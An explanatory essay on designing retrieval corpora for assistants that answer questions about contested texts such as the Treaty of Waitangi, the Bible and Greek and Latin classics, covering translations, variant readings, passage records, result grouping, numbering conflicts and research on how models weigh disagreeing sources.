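| What they keep (Article 2) | "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of lands, forests, fisheries and other property | *te tino rangatiratanga* over lands, villages and *taonga* | "the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship" over lands, villages and treasures |
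| Land sales (Article 2) | The Crown's "exclusive right of Preemption" | *te hokonga* | The chiefs "will sell" land to the Queen at an agreed price |

*Kāwanatanga* (the modern spelling) comes from *kāwana*, "governor". According to the Waitangi Tribunal's *Meaning of the treaty*, Māori knew the word from the New Testament, which applies it to Pontius Pilate, and from their dealings with the Governor of New South Wales. Both men governed on behalf of a distant ruler. *Rangatiratanga* is the authority of a *rangatira*, or chief.

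Stronger words were available. In 1835 a group of northern chiefs had signed a declaration of independence. According to *He Tirohanga o Kawa ki te Tiriti o Waitangi*, a 2001 government guide, its Māori text used *mana* for sovereign power and *rangatiratanga* for independence. A chief who relied on the Māori text of the treaty could reasonably think he was letting a governor control the settlers while he kept his own authority. A British official who read the English would think the chiefs had given up sovereignty and kept their property.

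Kawharu's English translation is an interpretation. Article 3 promises Māori the same *tikanga* as the people of England, which he translates as "rights and duties", but *tikanga* also means customs. In a note in the Waitangi Tribunal's *Translation of the te reo Māori text*, he argues that Māori could not have understood British rights and duties, so in a real sense the Queen was protecting Māori customs. The government history site NZHistory describes the Māori wording of this article as a fair translation of the English.

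DPMC leaves out that note. Kawharu also wrote that the chiefs could not have understood government in the sense of sovereignty, and DPMC adds, "This view is not universally held." The guidance an operator gets with the translation therefore depends on which official site they copy it from.

Some historians think people exaggerate the conflict between the English and Māori texts. CathNews' *The Treaty, in English or Māori, is still our best way forward* (2023), an opinion piece by Ned Fletcher's doctoral supervisor, draws on Fletcher's research to argue that nobody can still call the two completely different. Fletcher holds that the British wanted sovereignty mainly to govern settlers, and expected the tribes to go on governing themselves. If he is right, the dispute is partly about what "sovereignty" meant in English in 1840, and a better translation of the Māori would not settle it.

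### Which text has authority

New Zealand's courts do not rely on either text alone. They can enforce treaty rights only where a statute recognises them, and the statute at issue in *New Zealand Maori Council v Attorney General* (1987) barred the Crown from acting inconsistently with "the principles of the Treaty". The Court of Appeal therefore had to identify those principles. Its president, Sir Robin Cooke, relied on the spirit of the treaty and held that the differences between the texts did not matter for that case. He thought this approach suited the oral character of Māori tradition, and pointed out that nobody in 1840 could have foreseen the society the statute was written for. His judgment sets out Kawharu's translation, which both sides accepted, instead of the two official texts.

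The Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims against the Crown and makes recommendations, has to consider both texts. The *Treaty of Waitangi Act 1975* gives it "exclusive authority", for the purposes of the Act, to determine what the treaty means and to decide issues raised by the differences between them. In *Exclusive Authority*, Palmer (2025) concludes that this power probably covers only the Tribunal's own inquiries and recommendations. Courts may defer to its translations but don't have to.

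In its inquiries, the Tribunal has given the Māori text particular weight because most of the chiefs agreed to that text. According to the 2001 guide, the Māori text has over 500 signatures and the English text has 39. The Tribunal has also used the *contra proferentem* rule, under which an ambiguous term counts against the party that drafted it, here the Crown. It borrowed this approach from American cases on treaties with Native Americans. *The contra proferentem rule in the reports of the Waitangi Tribunal* argues that the circumstances in New Zealand were too different for the rule to fit, and that the Tribunal should simply interpret the treaty as a Māori document.

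Giving weight to the Māori text has not settled whether the chiefs ceded sovereignty. In 1988 the Waitangi Tribunal read it alongside statements from the time and was satisfied that they had, while keeping something like local government. In a report on claims from the far north, the Waitangi Tribunal (2014) found it "inescapable" that the chiefs who signed there in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. The courts accept that the Crown has sovereignty today, and the 2014 report did not address how the Crown acquired it. Ngā Toki Whakarururanga (2024), a Māori advocacy group, reports that a later panel, hearing a claim about a trade agreement, declined to apply the 2014 conclusion.

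To explain any of this, an assistant needs the main judgments and Tribunal reports, with their dates, as well as the three versions in the table.

### Searching in one language for a text in another

Suppose the corpus holds the English and Māori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi, along with Kawharu's translation of the Māori text, and a user asks in English, "Did Māori cede sovereignty?" A keyword search for "sovereignty" finds the English text but misses the Māori text and Kawharu's translation, which uses "government" instead. The model answers yes and cites Article 1 of the Treaty of Waitangi, which could refer to either the English or the Māori text.

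Vector search can do better if the embedding model is multilingual, meaning it was trained to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Such models tend to be weaker in languages with little digital text, and they can favour passages in the language of the question. Old spellings, such as the treaty's *wakaaetia* for modern Māori *whakaaetia*, may add to the difficulty. An operator should therefore test the search on the texts themselves before relying on it.

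Translating the question first creates a different problem, because the translator's word choice then affects which passages the search finds. One modern Māori equivalent of "sovereignty" is *rangatiratanga*. A search for that word finds Article 2 of the Treaty of Waitangi, where the Queen promises that the chiefs will keep it. Similarly, software that translates "virgin" into Hebrew will probably choose *betulah* and miss Isaiah 7:14, which uses *almah*.

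Word choice also affects searches within English. A keyword search for "virgin" in the RSV's Isaiah finds "virgin daughter of Zion", a name for Jerusalem, in chapter 37, but misses the disputed verse, Isaiah 7:14. A search of the whole RSV also finds Matthew's quotation of the verse, which does use "virgin", so the assistant may report Matthew's reading of Isaiah without showing the RSV's wording in Isaiah itself. The same search in the King James finds Isaiah 7:14, but nothing in the verse indicates to the model that the translation is disputed.

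A practical remedy is to use translations to find the passage, then fetch the original and any other translations by their shared reference. This takes some preparation because chapter and verse numbers don't always match across versions. The citation should also name the translation, because "Isaiah 7:14" alone suggests that the answer comes from Isaiah, when it may depend on a decision by the King James translators.

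### One translation, several, or the original as well

A single declared translation suits an assistant that serves one community. Users recognise the wording from worship and can check it against their own copy, while an unfamiliar version of a verse they know by heart looks like a mistake. The operator also needs only one licence. But the assistant will then give only one rendering of each disputed word, and even a single church may have no obvious translation to choose. American Catholics hear "virgin" when Isaiah 7:14 is read at Mass, but the current edition of the New American Bible, which their bishops sponsor, has "young woman".

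Licensing can affect the choice, because a translation can be under copyright even when the original is not. Many publishers of modern Bibles let people quote a few hundred verses without asking, but a corpus stores the whole book, so the operator usually needs permission. The King James and the American Standard Version are both free, but they have "virgin" in Isaiah 7:14. An operator who wants a free translation with "young woman" can use the Jewish Publication Society's Bible of 1917.

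Showing several translations side by side can alert users to a dispute. Someone who sees "virgin" next to "young woman" knows to ask why they differ, even if they can't read Hebrew. As with manuscripts, though, the number of translations on each side is poor evidence of which reading is right. Most English Bibles have "virgin", but many are revisions of earlier ones. It is therefore more useful to include two translations that disagree than six that agree. The drawbacks are extra licences, longer answers, and the risk that the model blends two translations into a quotation found in neither.

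Including the original text lets the assistant name a disputed word, such as the Hebrew *almah*, and lets users who know the language or have a dictionary check the answer. Most users need an explanation to make use of the original, so the corpus should also include a dictionary or commentary. Otherwise the model will explain the word from memory.

It isn't always clear which text is the original. The Māori text of the treaty is a translation of an English draft, which the 2001 guide suggests may be lost, but it is also the text that most of the chiefs signed. An assistant that answers questions about the treaty should have the Māori text, the English text, and Kawharu's translation with its notes. The labels need to distinguish "the English text" from "an English translation of the Māori text", since a model could easily confuse the two.

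### Machine translation on demand

The remaining option is to store only the original and have a language model translate each passage when someone asks about it. This is cheap and needs no licence for a published translation. It can also cover works that nobody has translated, or that have no published version in the user's language. But nobody reviews the translation before users see it, users can't look it up elsewhere, and its wording may change from one answer to the next.

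Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, tested how well models translate Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. They took ten passages of about 200 to 230 words from each of two works. *On Mixtures*, which explains his theory of bodily qualities, has two recent English translations, by Singer and van der Eijk (2018) and by Johnston (2020). *On the Composition of Drugs According to Kinds*, a collection of recipes, had never appeared in English. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated all 20 passages, producing 60 translations.

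At least two specialists marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model had produced it, and then settled their disagreements. They calculated a score as follows:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) / number of words

The published scores imply that words were counted in the English translations, which were longer than the Greek, so one critical error lowered the score by roughly 8 to 10 points. A score below 87 was a fail.

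The models averaged 95.2 on *On Mixtures* and 79.9 on the drug recipes. Two recipe passages, full of names for minerals and plants, account for most of the difference. On one of them, Gemini scored 65.8, Claude 21.8 and ChatGPT 0. Without those two passages, the recipe average rises to 91.4.

That average makes the other recipe passages look safer than they were. Under a stricter rule that fails a translation for any critical error, 87% of the translations of *On Mixtures* passed, but only 43% of the recipe translations did. Even without the three hardest recipe passages, the rate was only 62%. The stricter rule is the better guide for an assistant because few of its users could spot a critical error in fluent English.

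Rare words were the best predictor of failure. Zainaldin and colleagues counted a word as rare if it appeared fewer than 50 times in a collection of ancient Greek texts of about 10 million words. Such words made up 40% or more of the two worst passages and less than 25% of every other passage. Among the recipes, the correlation between the share of rare words and the score was −0.97, but it weakened to −0.71 without those two passages. The measure is therefore good for identifying extreme cases but less reliable for ranking ordinary ones. Scholars are unsure what some of the mistranslated terms mean, but other mistranslated terms have clear English equivalents.

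The models may have done better on *On Mixtures* partly because its published translations were in their training data. The researchers found some signs of this but could not be sure, since the two works also differ in difficulty. They tested models from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. They did not repeat any translation to check whether the wording stayed the same, which an operator would want to know before translating on demand.

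The study also compared the specialists' scores with seven automatic measures, which rate a machine translation by its similarity to a human one. The researchers scored each of the 30 machine translations of *On Mixtures* against both published versions. Four measures that count matching words or characters gave the higher score against Johnston's version in 67–73% of cases, while COMET, a neural network trained on human ratings, favored Singer and van der Eijk's in 77%. These results show that a tester who uses one measure and one reference may be rewarding resemblance to a particular translator, though they don't show which published translation is better. If the reference for Isaiah 7:14 were the King James, for example, a measure that counts matching words would mark down "young woman".

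None of the seven measures tracked the specialists' judgement on *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. The measures did better on the recipes, where quality varied more, but still missed some very bad translations. COMET gave 73.3 out of 100 to the ChatGPT translation that the specialists scored at 0. BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases, gave 9.1 to one that they scored at 95.7.

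An operator who translates on demand can use the rare-word count to decide which passages a specialist should review first. Zainaldin and colleagues also suggest telling the model to keep an uncertain term in the original language, with its best guess in brackets, though they haven't tested this. Their own prompt asked for "only the English translation, no explanations", so the models couldn't flag uncertain terms. Flagging matters most for disputed words, which may be common words. For Isaiah 7:14, a model's training data almost certainly included both "virgin" and "young woman", but a model that may return only a translation has to pick one without mentioning the other.

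## Recording variants and disputes so that retrieval finds them

Even if an operator chooses good editions and translations, the assistant may never mention a dispute. Scholars usually record disputes in footnotes, which are seldom kept when a book is converted to digital text. Even when they are kept, a search for the passage may not find them.

### Why digital texts lose their notes

Damon complained in 2016 that digital libraries of Greek and Latin routinely omit the critical apparatus, the notes that record variant readings. In one of Ovid's love poems, for example, the speaker addresses the goddess of the dawn. The five modern editions that Damon compared all print the same first line, including the one-letter preposition *a*, but their notes show that the principal manuscripts lack it. With the preposition, the verb is in the present tense, so Dawn is on her way and the speaker begs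 her to wait. Without it, she has already come and the poem is a reproach. An assistant that had all five texts but none of the notes would find the same line in each and miss the variant.

Fischer (2017), in *Digital Corpora and Scholarly Editions of Latin Texts*, offers several explanations for the loss of the apparatus. Commercial publishers may want the digital text to lead readers to the printed edition, which they still need for accurate citation. University libraries have no such motive, but digitising plain text is fairly easy, while encoding an apparatus full of abbreviations takes time and skill. German copyright law might also leave an editor's text of an ancient author free to copy but protect the apparatus. Many researchers want only plain text, for counting words or for search and retrieval.

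Damon quotes the textual critic Michael Reeve, who in 2000 saw "a danger that electronic texts will be trusted further than any text merits", however accurate the copy. Jovanović (2018) describes a case of this in *Lucian's Cynicus shows limits of digital Ancient Greek philology*. In a dialogue once attributed to Lucian, a philosopher compares people ruled by their passions to riders on runaway horses. The main subscription database of Greek literature has a verb that means they don't know what they are about to "suffer". Jovanović spent a whole day online establishing that five editions from 1743 to 1858 have "fall" instead. The database's text comes from a 1967 edition, which Jovanović says has in practice become the standard text, since subscribers feel no need to look elsewhere. The 1967 editor may well be right, because the older editions' exact form apparently has no support in the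 main manuscript families. But someone using the database would have no reason to suspect that other editions differ.

### How much has changed

Most Latin texts online still have no apparatus, according to Huskey's *The Digital Latin Library* (2026). Huskey names a few exceptions, including Musisque Deoque, an archive of Latin poetry. Huskey also runs a series of new digital editions meant to fill the gap, which let readers swap variant readings in and out of the main text (Digital Latin Library, *About the Library of Digital Latin Texts*). But only two of the seven titles Huskey lists had appeared, both parts of medieval works. Outside funding has dwindled, leaving what Huskey calls "a skeleton crew of one". In May 2026, Huskey's *Update on the DLL Catalog* announced that the project would freeze its separate catalogue of Latin texts, with tens of thousands of records still unprocessed.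 Machine learning had helped only unevenly with the backlog.

The best-known free collection of Greek texts is the Perseus Digital Library. *Las grandes bibliotecas de textos griegos y latinos* (Criado) reports that it avoids copyright problems by using editions from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, without their apparatus. Software is no longer the main obstacle to including an apparatus, since *The Sixth Generation of the Perseus Digital Library* (Crane, Tauber and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that stores textual notes as a type of commentary and can display them. In April 2026, Perseus Digital Library's *Updates to the Scaife Viewer* announced the first steps towards adding dictionaries and commentaries to its current reading software. These will help people with difficult words, but they don't replace an apparatus.

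Better scanning won't necessarily restore the notes either. *Structure-Aware Text Recognition for Ancient Greek Critical Editions* (Angleraud, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to transcribe printed Greek editions, the best of which got only about 1% of characters wrong on a typical page. But the researchers left out the foot of the page, where editors print their variants. They point out that in several countries, including France and Germany, different copyright rules apply to those variants.

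For most works, then, an operator can't simply download the apparatus, so someone has to write notes for the passages where a dispute matters to users.

### A record for each passage

The corpus needs stable passage identifiers so that notes can be attached to specific passages. Perseus uses identifiers such as `urn:cts:greekLit:tlg0012.tlg001.perseus-grc2:1.1-1.7`. From left to right, this specifies Greek literature, the Homeric poems, the *Iliad*, one edition of it, and lines 1 to 7 of book 1. Because the identifier names the work and the edition separately, software can look up the same lines in another edition.

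Criado describes some weaknesses of this scheme. The standard lists of works leave out many late and medieval texts, scholars sometimes reattribute works, and different projects sometimes use different identifiers. Huskey's project therefore stores several identifiers for each work, a sensible precaution for any corpus.

Because an identifier doesn't show whether anyone disputes the passage, the operator can put that in a record, as in this example for Mark 16:9–20. In verse 8, the women who found Jesus's tomb empty run away and tell nobody. The next twelve verses describe Jesus appearing to his followers and ascending to heaven.

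| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work and passage | Gospel of Mark, 16:9–20 |
| Edition | Nestle-Aland, 28th edition (2012), which has the passage in double brackets |
| Witnesses without it | Codex Sinaiticus and Codex Vaticanus, both fourth century |
| Witnesses with it | Codex Alexandrinus (fifth century) and the great majority of later Greek manuscripts |
| Earliest evidence for it | Irenaeus, a bishop, quotes verse 19 in about 180 |
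| Translation | American Standard Version (1901), which has a marginal note about the omission |
| Standing as Mark's own words | Disputed; most textual scholars think someone else added the passage |
| Standing as scripture | Accepted by Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches |
| Linked variants | An ending at verse 8; a different, shorter ending after verse 8; both endings together |
| Note for the model | "The two oldest complete copies of Mark end at verse 8. Most scholars think another writer added verses 9–20, but they were in use by about 180, and most churches accept them as scripture." |
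| Reviewed | Name of the specialist and date |

The record has two lines for standing because scholars can doubt that an author wrote a passage that a church accepts as scripture. With only one label, "disputed" would mislead a Catholic who asked whether the verses belong in the Bible, and "accepted" would mislead a student who asked whether Mark wrote them. For a point of Islamic law, the witness fields would instead list the school that holds each position.

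The earliest evidence for the passage is older than either of the manuscripts that lack it, so "missing from the oldest manuscripts" doesn't mean that someone added it after those manuscripts were copied. A record with only one date field couldn't hold both the date of the earliest evidence and the dates of the manuscripts.

The most useful field is probably the note. Damon would rather preserve the notes of five editors than the readings of five manuscripts. But traditional notes are very compressed. An editor of Ovid's *Metamorphoses* marks a doubtful phrase only with *suspectum*, "suspect", and leaves readers to work out why. A language model may expand such a note correctly, but it may also invent the editor's reasons, so a specialist should write the explanation as an ordinary sentence. Writing a new explanation also avoids copying the wording of notes that are under copyright, although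 the operator may still need legal advice.

The records can't cover everything. New Testament manuscripts differ in a vast number of places, mostly in spelling or word order, and if an assistant attached a warning to every verse, users would learn to ignore the warnings. It makes more sense to begin with passages where the difference affects meaning, doctrine or practice. Choosing these passages also takes judgement, so the operator should record who chose them.

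### When one verse fills every slot

In Mark 16:18, Jesus promises that believers will pick up snakes and that deadly drinks won't hurt them. A few American churches handle venomous snakes in worship because of this verse, and some of their members have died of bites.

Suppose a corpus holds five English Bibles and stores the marginal note on Mark 16:9–20 as a separate passage. A user asks, "Does the Bible say believers can pick up snakes without being hurt?" The software sends the model the five closest matches. The five translations of Mark 16:18 have nearly the same meaning and nearly the same vectors, so they take all five slots. The note might rank 34th because it is about manuscripts and doesn't mention snakes.

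The middle column shows what the model receives. The right-hand column shows what it would receive if the software grouped the results by passage.

| Slot | Ungrouped | Grouped, with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark 16:18, King James Version | Mark 16:18, American Standard Version, **with the note on verses 9–20** |
| 2 | Mark 16:18, Webster's Bible | Luke 10:19, on power to tread on snakes |
| 3 | Mark 16:18, American Standard Version | Acts 28:3–6, on Paul surviving a snakebite |
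| 4 | Mark 16:18, Douay-Rheims | Psalm 91:13, on trampling snakes |
| 5 | Mark 16:18, World English Bible | Isaiah 11:8, on a child playing by a snake's hole |

With the ungrouped results, the model will probably answer yes and cite five Bibles, which look like five sources but are translations of one verse. If the results are grouped, it can answer that Mark 16:18 contains this promise, that early copies lack the verse, and that Luke has a similar saying. It can also distinguish the promise from the story about Paul.

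Raising the limit from five slots to 25 wouldn't help here. If each of the five passages in the right-hand column has five near-identical translations, those could fill all 25 slots, leaving no room for the note.

The software can produce the grouped results as follows:

1. Fetch a larger set of candidates, perhaps 50.
2. Put candidates with the same work and passage reference into one group, whatever their translation.
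3. Rank each group by its best match and keep the top five groups.
4. Choose a translation from each group according to the assistant's policy or the user's stated tradition.
5. Look up every record whose range includes the passage, and add its note to the text that the model receives.

The last step has to handle verse ranges, because software that looks only for a record labelled "Mark 16:18" will miss one labelled "Mark 16:9–20". Adding the note after the search is also better than storing it inside each verse beforehand, because a long note about manuscripts would change the verse's vector and could make the verse harder to find with a question about snakes.

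Grouping can hide disagreements between translations. If the software keeps only one version of Isaiah 7:14, the user sees "virgin" or "young woman" but not both. The record should mark verses where translations differ in substance, and the software should send at least one translation from each side. It should also group passages without deleting any.

A model can include the note in its answer only if it receives the note, but receiving it doesn't guarantee that the answer will include it. How models weigh conflicting passages is a separate problem.

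### When the same number means different passages

Grouping by reference works only if the references match. The psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd" is Psalm 23 in most English Bibles but Psalm 22 in the Greek Septuagint, the Latin Vulgate and the Douay-Rheims, a Catholic translation of the Vulgate. In most English Bibles, Psalm 22 begins "My God, my God, why hast thou forsaken me?" If software groups by number alone, it will treat these two psalms as translations of each other. An assistant asked about Psalm 22 could then quote the wrong psalm, even though the quotation is exact and the citation is real.

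Subtracting one doesn't always fix the problem, because the Greek and Latin tradition joins some psalms and splits others:

| Hebrew numbering, used in most English Bibles | Greek and Latin numbering |
|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9 |
| 11–113 | 10–112 |
| 114 and 115 | 113 |
| 116 | 114 and 115 |
| 117–146 | 116–145 |
| 147 | 146 and 147 |
| 148–150 | 148–150 |

Verse numbers can differ as well. "Have mercy upon me, O God" is Psalm 51:1 in the King James Version. Hebrew Bibles count the psalm's heading as two verses, so there it is 51:3, and in the Vulgate it is 50:3. The user's church doesn't settle which numbering they mean, because many modern Catholic Bibles use the Hebrew numbers.

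Hadith numbers cause similar confusion. In a widely used numbering of Muslim's collection, hadith 1 is a warning against lying about the Prophet, and hadith 8 is a report in which the angel Gabriel questions him about faith. An older English translation numbers the Gabriel report 1 because it starts counting after the introduction. A citation to "Muslim 1" could therefore refer to either report.

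Older reference systems also stay in use long after scholars have stopped trusting the editions they come from. Angleraud and colleagues give the example of the *Patrologia Graeca*, a large series of Greek Christian texts. Scholars still cite its numbering but often consider its texts inadequate, so newer editions have their own divisions and keep the old numbers in the margin. Software reads these numbers less accurately than the words. The model that made so few errors in the text scored only 79.5 out of 100 for reference markers, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly added ones. An operator who checks a scanned text only for spelling could miss these errors.

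The safest approach is to give each passage one internal identifier and to store any other numbers it has with the name of the numbering system each comes from. When a user gives a bare number that fits two passages, the assistant can quote the opening words of each and ask which one the user means.

### Repaired text that looks like an edition

Some digital texts now contain wording that no editor has checked. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, assembled about 361 million words of ancient Greek to train a model that restores damaged texts and analyses grammar. About 90 million words were clean enough to keep unchanged. They had a language model repair the other 271 million, which came from poor scans. They told it to correct only common scanning errors and to discard text rather than invent it, but they report no manual check of whether it did so. They also had the same model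 translate 676,000 Latin passages into ancient Greek as extra training material.

They keep these tiers separate and labeled, and warn that using the repaired tier as a scholarly source could spread uncorrected errors. Repaired text may be good enough for training a model, but in an assistant's corpus a fluent repair could pass for an author's words, and a user would have no easy way to spot it.

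The same danger applies to words that a model supplies for gaps in damaged texts. In a test on six recently edited inscriptions, Stoicheia's first suggestion was exactly right for 64% of the gaps, better than any earlier system tested. That makes it useful to an editor who can weigh its suggestions, but if someone pasted those suggestions into a corpus without brackets or labels, more than a third would be wrong.

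Labels can disappear when someone converts a file. Crane and colleagues describe a project that moved grammatical annotations into a new format and at first lost the annotators' names because the format had no place for them. The label "machine-repaired" should therefore be in each passage's record, not just in a folder name or covering document. An operator can also exclude machine-repaired text from quotations and use it only to help find a passage in a proper edition.

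Many of Stoicheia's scanned books had no identifier showing which were editions of the same work, so the researchers matched them by content. An operator could find and group possible duplicates the same way, and have a person check matches that involve disputed texts.

### Relevant passages that are not in force

A passage can be genuine and relevant without having authority over the question. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this with invented company records, including policies, drafts, expired waivers and research notes. A model chose an action in five situations, three times each. With plain retrieval, it chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records that did not govern the case. It did so even though its input included each record's status and instructions to reject drafts, expired waivers and research notes.

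All six errors came from the two situations where no record governed the decision. The model apparently treated the closest records as authorities because it had nothing better to cite. An assistant that lacks 2 Maccabees could likewise treat a loosely related verse about the dead as an authority.

Salas also tried a separate step in which a model first judged which records applied. There were no unsupported citations in 15 runs when this step ran only after the model had signalled a need for it, and two when it always ran. The tests were small, Salas wrote them, and the extra step required more calls to the model, so the results don't show how much it would help elsewhere.

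Stricter rules can block too much. One of Salas's rules blocked a decision whenever a required type of source was missing. It worked on the original cases, but when other AI agents prepared 30 new sets of records, it blocked the seven complete sets as well as the 23 incomplete ones. An operator who makes an assistant refuse whenever a field in a passage's record is empty may get a similar result.

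Outdated versions need separate attention. In *ContextNest*, Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues (2026) describe software that limits an assistant to approved, current documents. They added outdated versions of six documents to a collection and asked 30 questions whose answers had changed. Selecting current documents by subject tags led to 29 correct answers, compared with 28 for keyword search that included the old versions and 27 for keyword search that excluded them.

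These differences are too small to show much, especially since keyword search did slightly better with the outdated documents than without them. In at least one case, the tags led to the right document when keyword search missed it, but for reasons unrelated to versions. The first author's company develops the software, and the paper presents the test as a demonstration, not a benchmark. But one answer does illustrate the danger. When asked which format a company's software used for error messages, the model confidently described the retired one.

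Operators should mark a contested text "superseded" only if a body with the power to replace it has done so. The Catholic Church replaced its catechism's paragraph on the death penalty in 2018, so an assistant asked what the church teaches now should use the new paragraph. It still needs the earlier wording to answer questions about what changed. The Waitangi Tribunal's 2014 report is newer than its 1988 one, but always preferring the newest document would hide a disagreement that users may be asking about. Neither Hafs nor Warsh supersedes the other. Operators should therefore filter out superseded texts only for questions about what is in force, and otherwise keep them with the label visible.

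Sulpovar and colleagues also found that repeating a search may not reproduce its results. They ran 50 questions 20 times each on 1,060 documents. Keyword search returned the same documents every time, but vector search results varied for 40 of the questions. The researchers had deliberately rebuilt the vector index in different orders and used a fast, less thorough search setting, so a stable system might vary less. Even so, an operator who wants to investigate an answer later should save the identifiers and versions of the passages the model received.

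### Different tools for different questions

An assistant can answer some questions without searching for similar passages. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes an Arabic and English assistant that sorts Islamic questions into nine types and sends each to a suitable tool. Requests for a specific Qur'anic verse go to a lookup that returns the stored text word for word, and questions about how often a word occurs go to a database that counts. Questions about legal rulings go to retrieval, while those about *zakat* (obligatory almsgiving) and inheritance go to calculators that follow fixed rules.

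The inheritance calculator also stores disagreements between Sunni schools. Where they divide an estate differently, it can return parallel results, such as the Hanafi division and the majority one, so the answer doesn't depend on which school's text ranks higher in a search. It covers only Sunni law, and Twelver Shia law has different rules, so its answers need labels, just as passages do.

Fanar-Sadiq answered 65.4% of questions correctly on a test designed to expose invented answers, compared with 48.2% for its underlying model and 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. On multiple-choice inheritance questions, it scored 72.2%, above the underlying model's 63.5% but far below Gemini's 94.5%. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the system may calculate the right shares and then pick the wrong option. Fanar-Sadiq's additions to the underlying model seem to help, but these scores don't separate the effect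 of sorting questions from that of retrieval or checking.

Sorting questions by type can also introduce errors. The classifier chose the right type for 90.1% of 700 test questions, so about one in ten could go to the wrong tool. Exact tools also depend on the edition they use. A database that counts the Qur'an's verses correctly may give 6,236, the usual total in Hafs editions, but other traditional ways of dividing the verses give different totals.

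An exact lookup can also bypass the record of a dispute. If a user asks for Mark 16:18, the lookup tool will return the verse without error but omit the note about the dispute, unless the operator has connected the passage records to that tool as well as to the search.

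## How models choose between retrieved sources that disagree

An answer can be one-sided even if the search finds passages from both sides of a dispute, with their notes attached, because models tend to rely on some sources more than others. This tendency comes from training, so balancing the retrieval corpus doesn't remove it.

### Government, newspaper or stranger

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested models on invented facts, so that no model could already know the answer. In one example, two tables about a fictional woman, Sarah Kim, differ only in her date of birth, and the model has to choose a date. One table comes from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a made-up government office, and the other from a social media account. The researchers built 7,440 such pairs and attributed the tables to government agencies, newspapers, named individuals or social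 media accounts. They tested 13 models that anyone can download, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

For each pair, they measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of the model choosing answer A:

preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

If naming the sources raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 60%, for example, the model prefers A's source to B's by 10 percentage points. Many models also strongly tended to choose the first or the second table regardless of its content, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. Models with a stronger position bias tended to have weaker source preferences (a correlation of −0.4), which suggests that the bias masked some of the preference.

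Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both agencies and newspapers above the other two. Agreement between the models' rankings was 0.74 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

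This ranking is sensible for birth dates, since a civil registry is more likely to be right than a stranger online. It is less sensible when the government is a party to the dispute, as the Crown is in arguments about the Treaty of Waitangi. Schuster and colleagues also warn that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official account. The study didn't test disagreements about interpretation, so the ranking may not apply to them.

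Repetition could reverse the ranking. When two social media accounts each supplied the same table and a government agency supplied a different one, all 13 models switched to the social media version, with an average shift of about 34 points. The shift was almost as large (30 points) when the same account's table appeared twice, which added no evidence. But when the table appeared once with both accounts listed above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models stayed with the government version, so they were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

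A corpus with several translations of one work repeats text in this way, so the model may give a verse with several near-identical versions too much weight against a passage that appears once. This is another reason to group results by reference. When several sources have the same wording, the software can send the text to the model once, with a list of the sources.

The researchers also tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect but usually didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. The researchers trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. In comparisons between a government source and an unnamed one, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept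 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. The researchers acknowledge that removing duplicates would also have worked in their simple tests. For most operators, that is much easier than training a model.

Most of the models also favored one of the conflicting answers even when the sources couldn't settle the question. When neither table names a source, the tables don't show which date of birth is correct for Sarah Kim. Yet when the researchers offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a model that reasons before answering might do better.

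### The same article under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) measured 12 models' preferences among the names of real news outlets, academic journals and online shops in two ways. In the direct test, the researchers asked a model which of two outlets had higher journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they showed it two articles with equivalent content under different outlets' names and asked which one it would publish. They then calculated the share of comparisons each outlet won. If only content mattered, every outlet would win about half.

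The standard deviation of these shares measures how strong a model's preferences are. A model that always followed one strict ranking would have a standard deviation of about 29 points. For news outlets, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 29.0 in the direct test and 18.1 in the indirect one, so its preferences were weaker in practice than when stated but still substantial. Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, scored 6.7 and 10.7.

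The order of the outlets could also differ between the two tests. Similarly, in experiments by Schuster and colleagues, models' stated preferences contradicted their behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. An operator therefore can't find out which sources a model favours just by asking it.

Models with strong preferences ranked the sources in similar orders, while small models agreed less with the others. Khan and colleagues suggest that the rankings are similar because models learn from much of the same web text. If so, an operator who checks one model's answers with another company's model may miss a bias that both models share. But later training can change the preferences. Of two models built on Llama 3.1 8B, the one trained by Meta scored 19.0 in the indirect test on news and the one trained by DeepSeek scored 4.1.

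Context often changed the models' preferences in sensible ways. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about medicine, but only 19% when they were about computer vision. A model would be making the same kind of distinction if it treated the Catholic catechism as the best source on Catholic teaching but not on Baptist beliefs. Context made less difference for news outlets, perhaps because most of them cover a wide range of subjects.

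GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its social media handle. Operators should therefore label sources consistently, since a model might choose a book more often under its full title than under an abbreviation or a file name.

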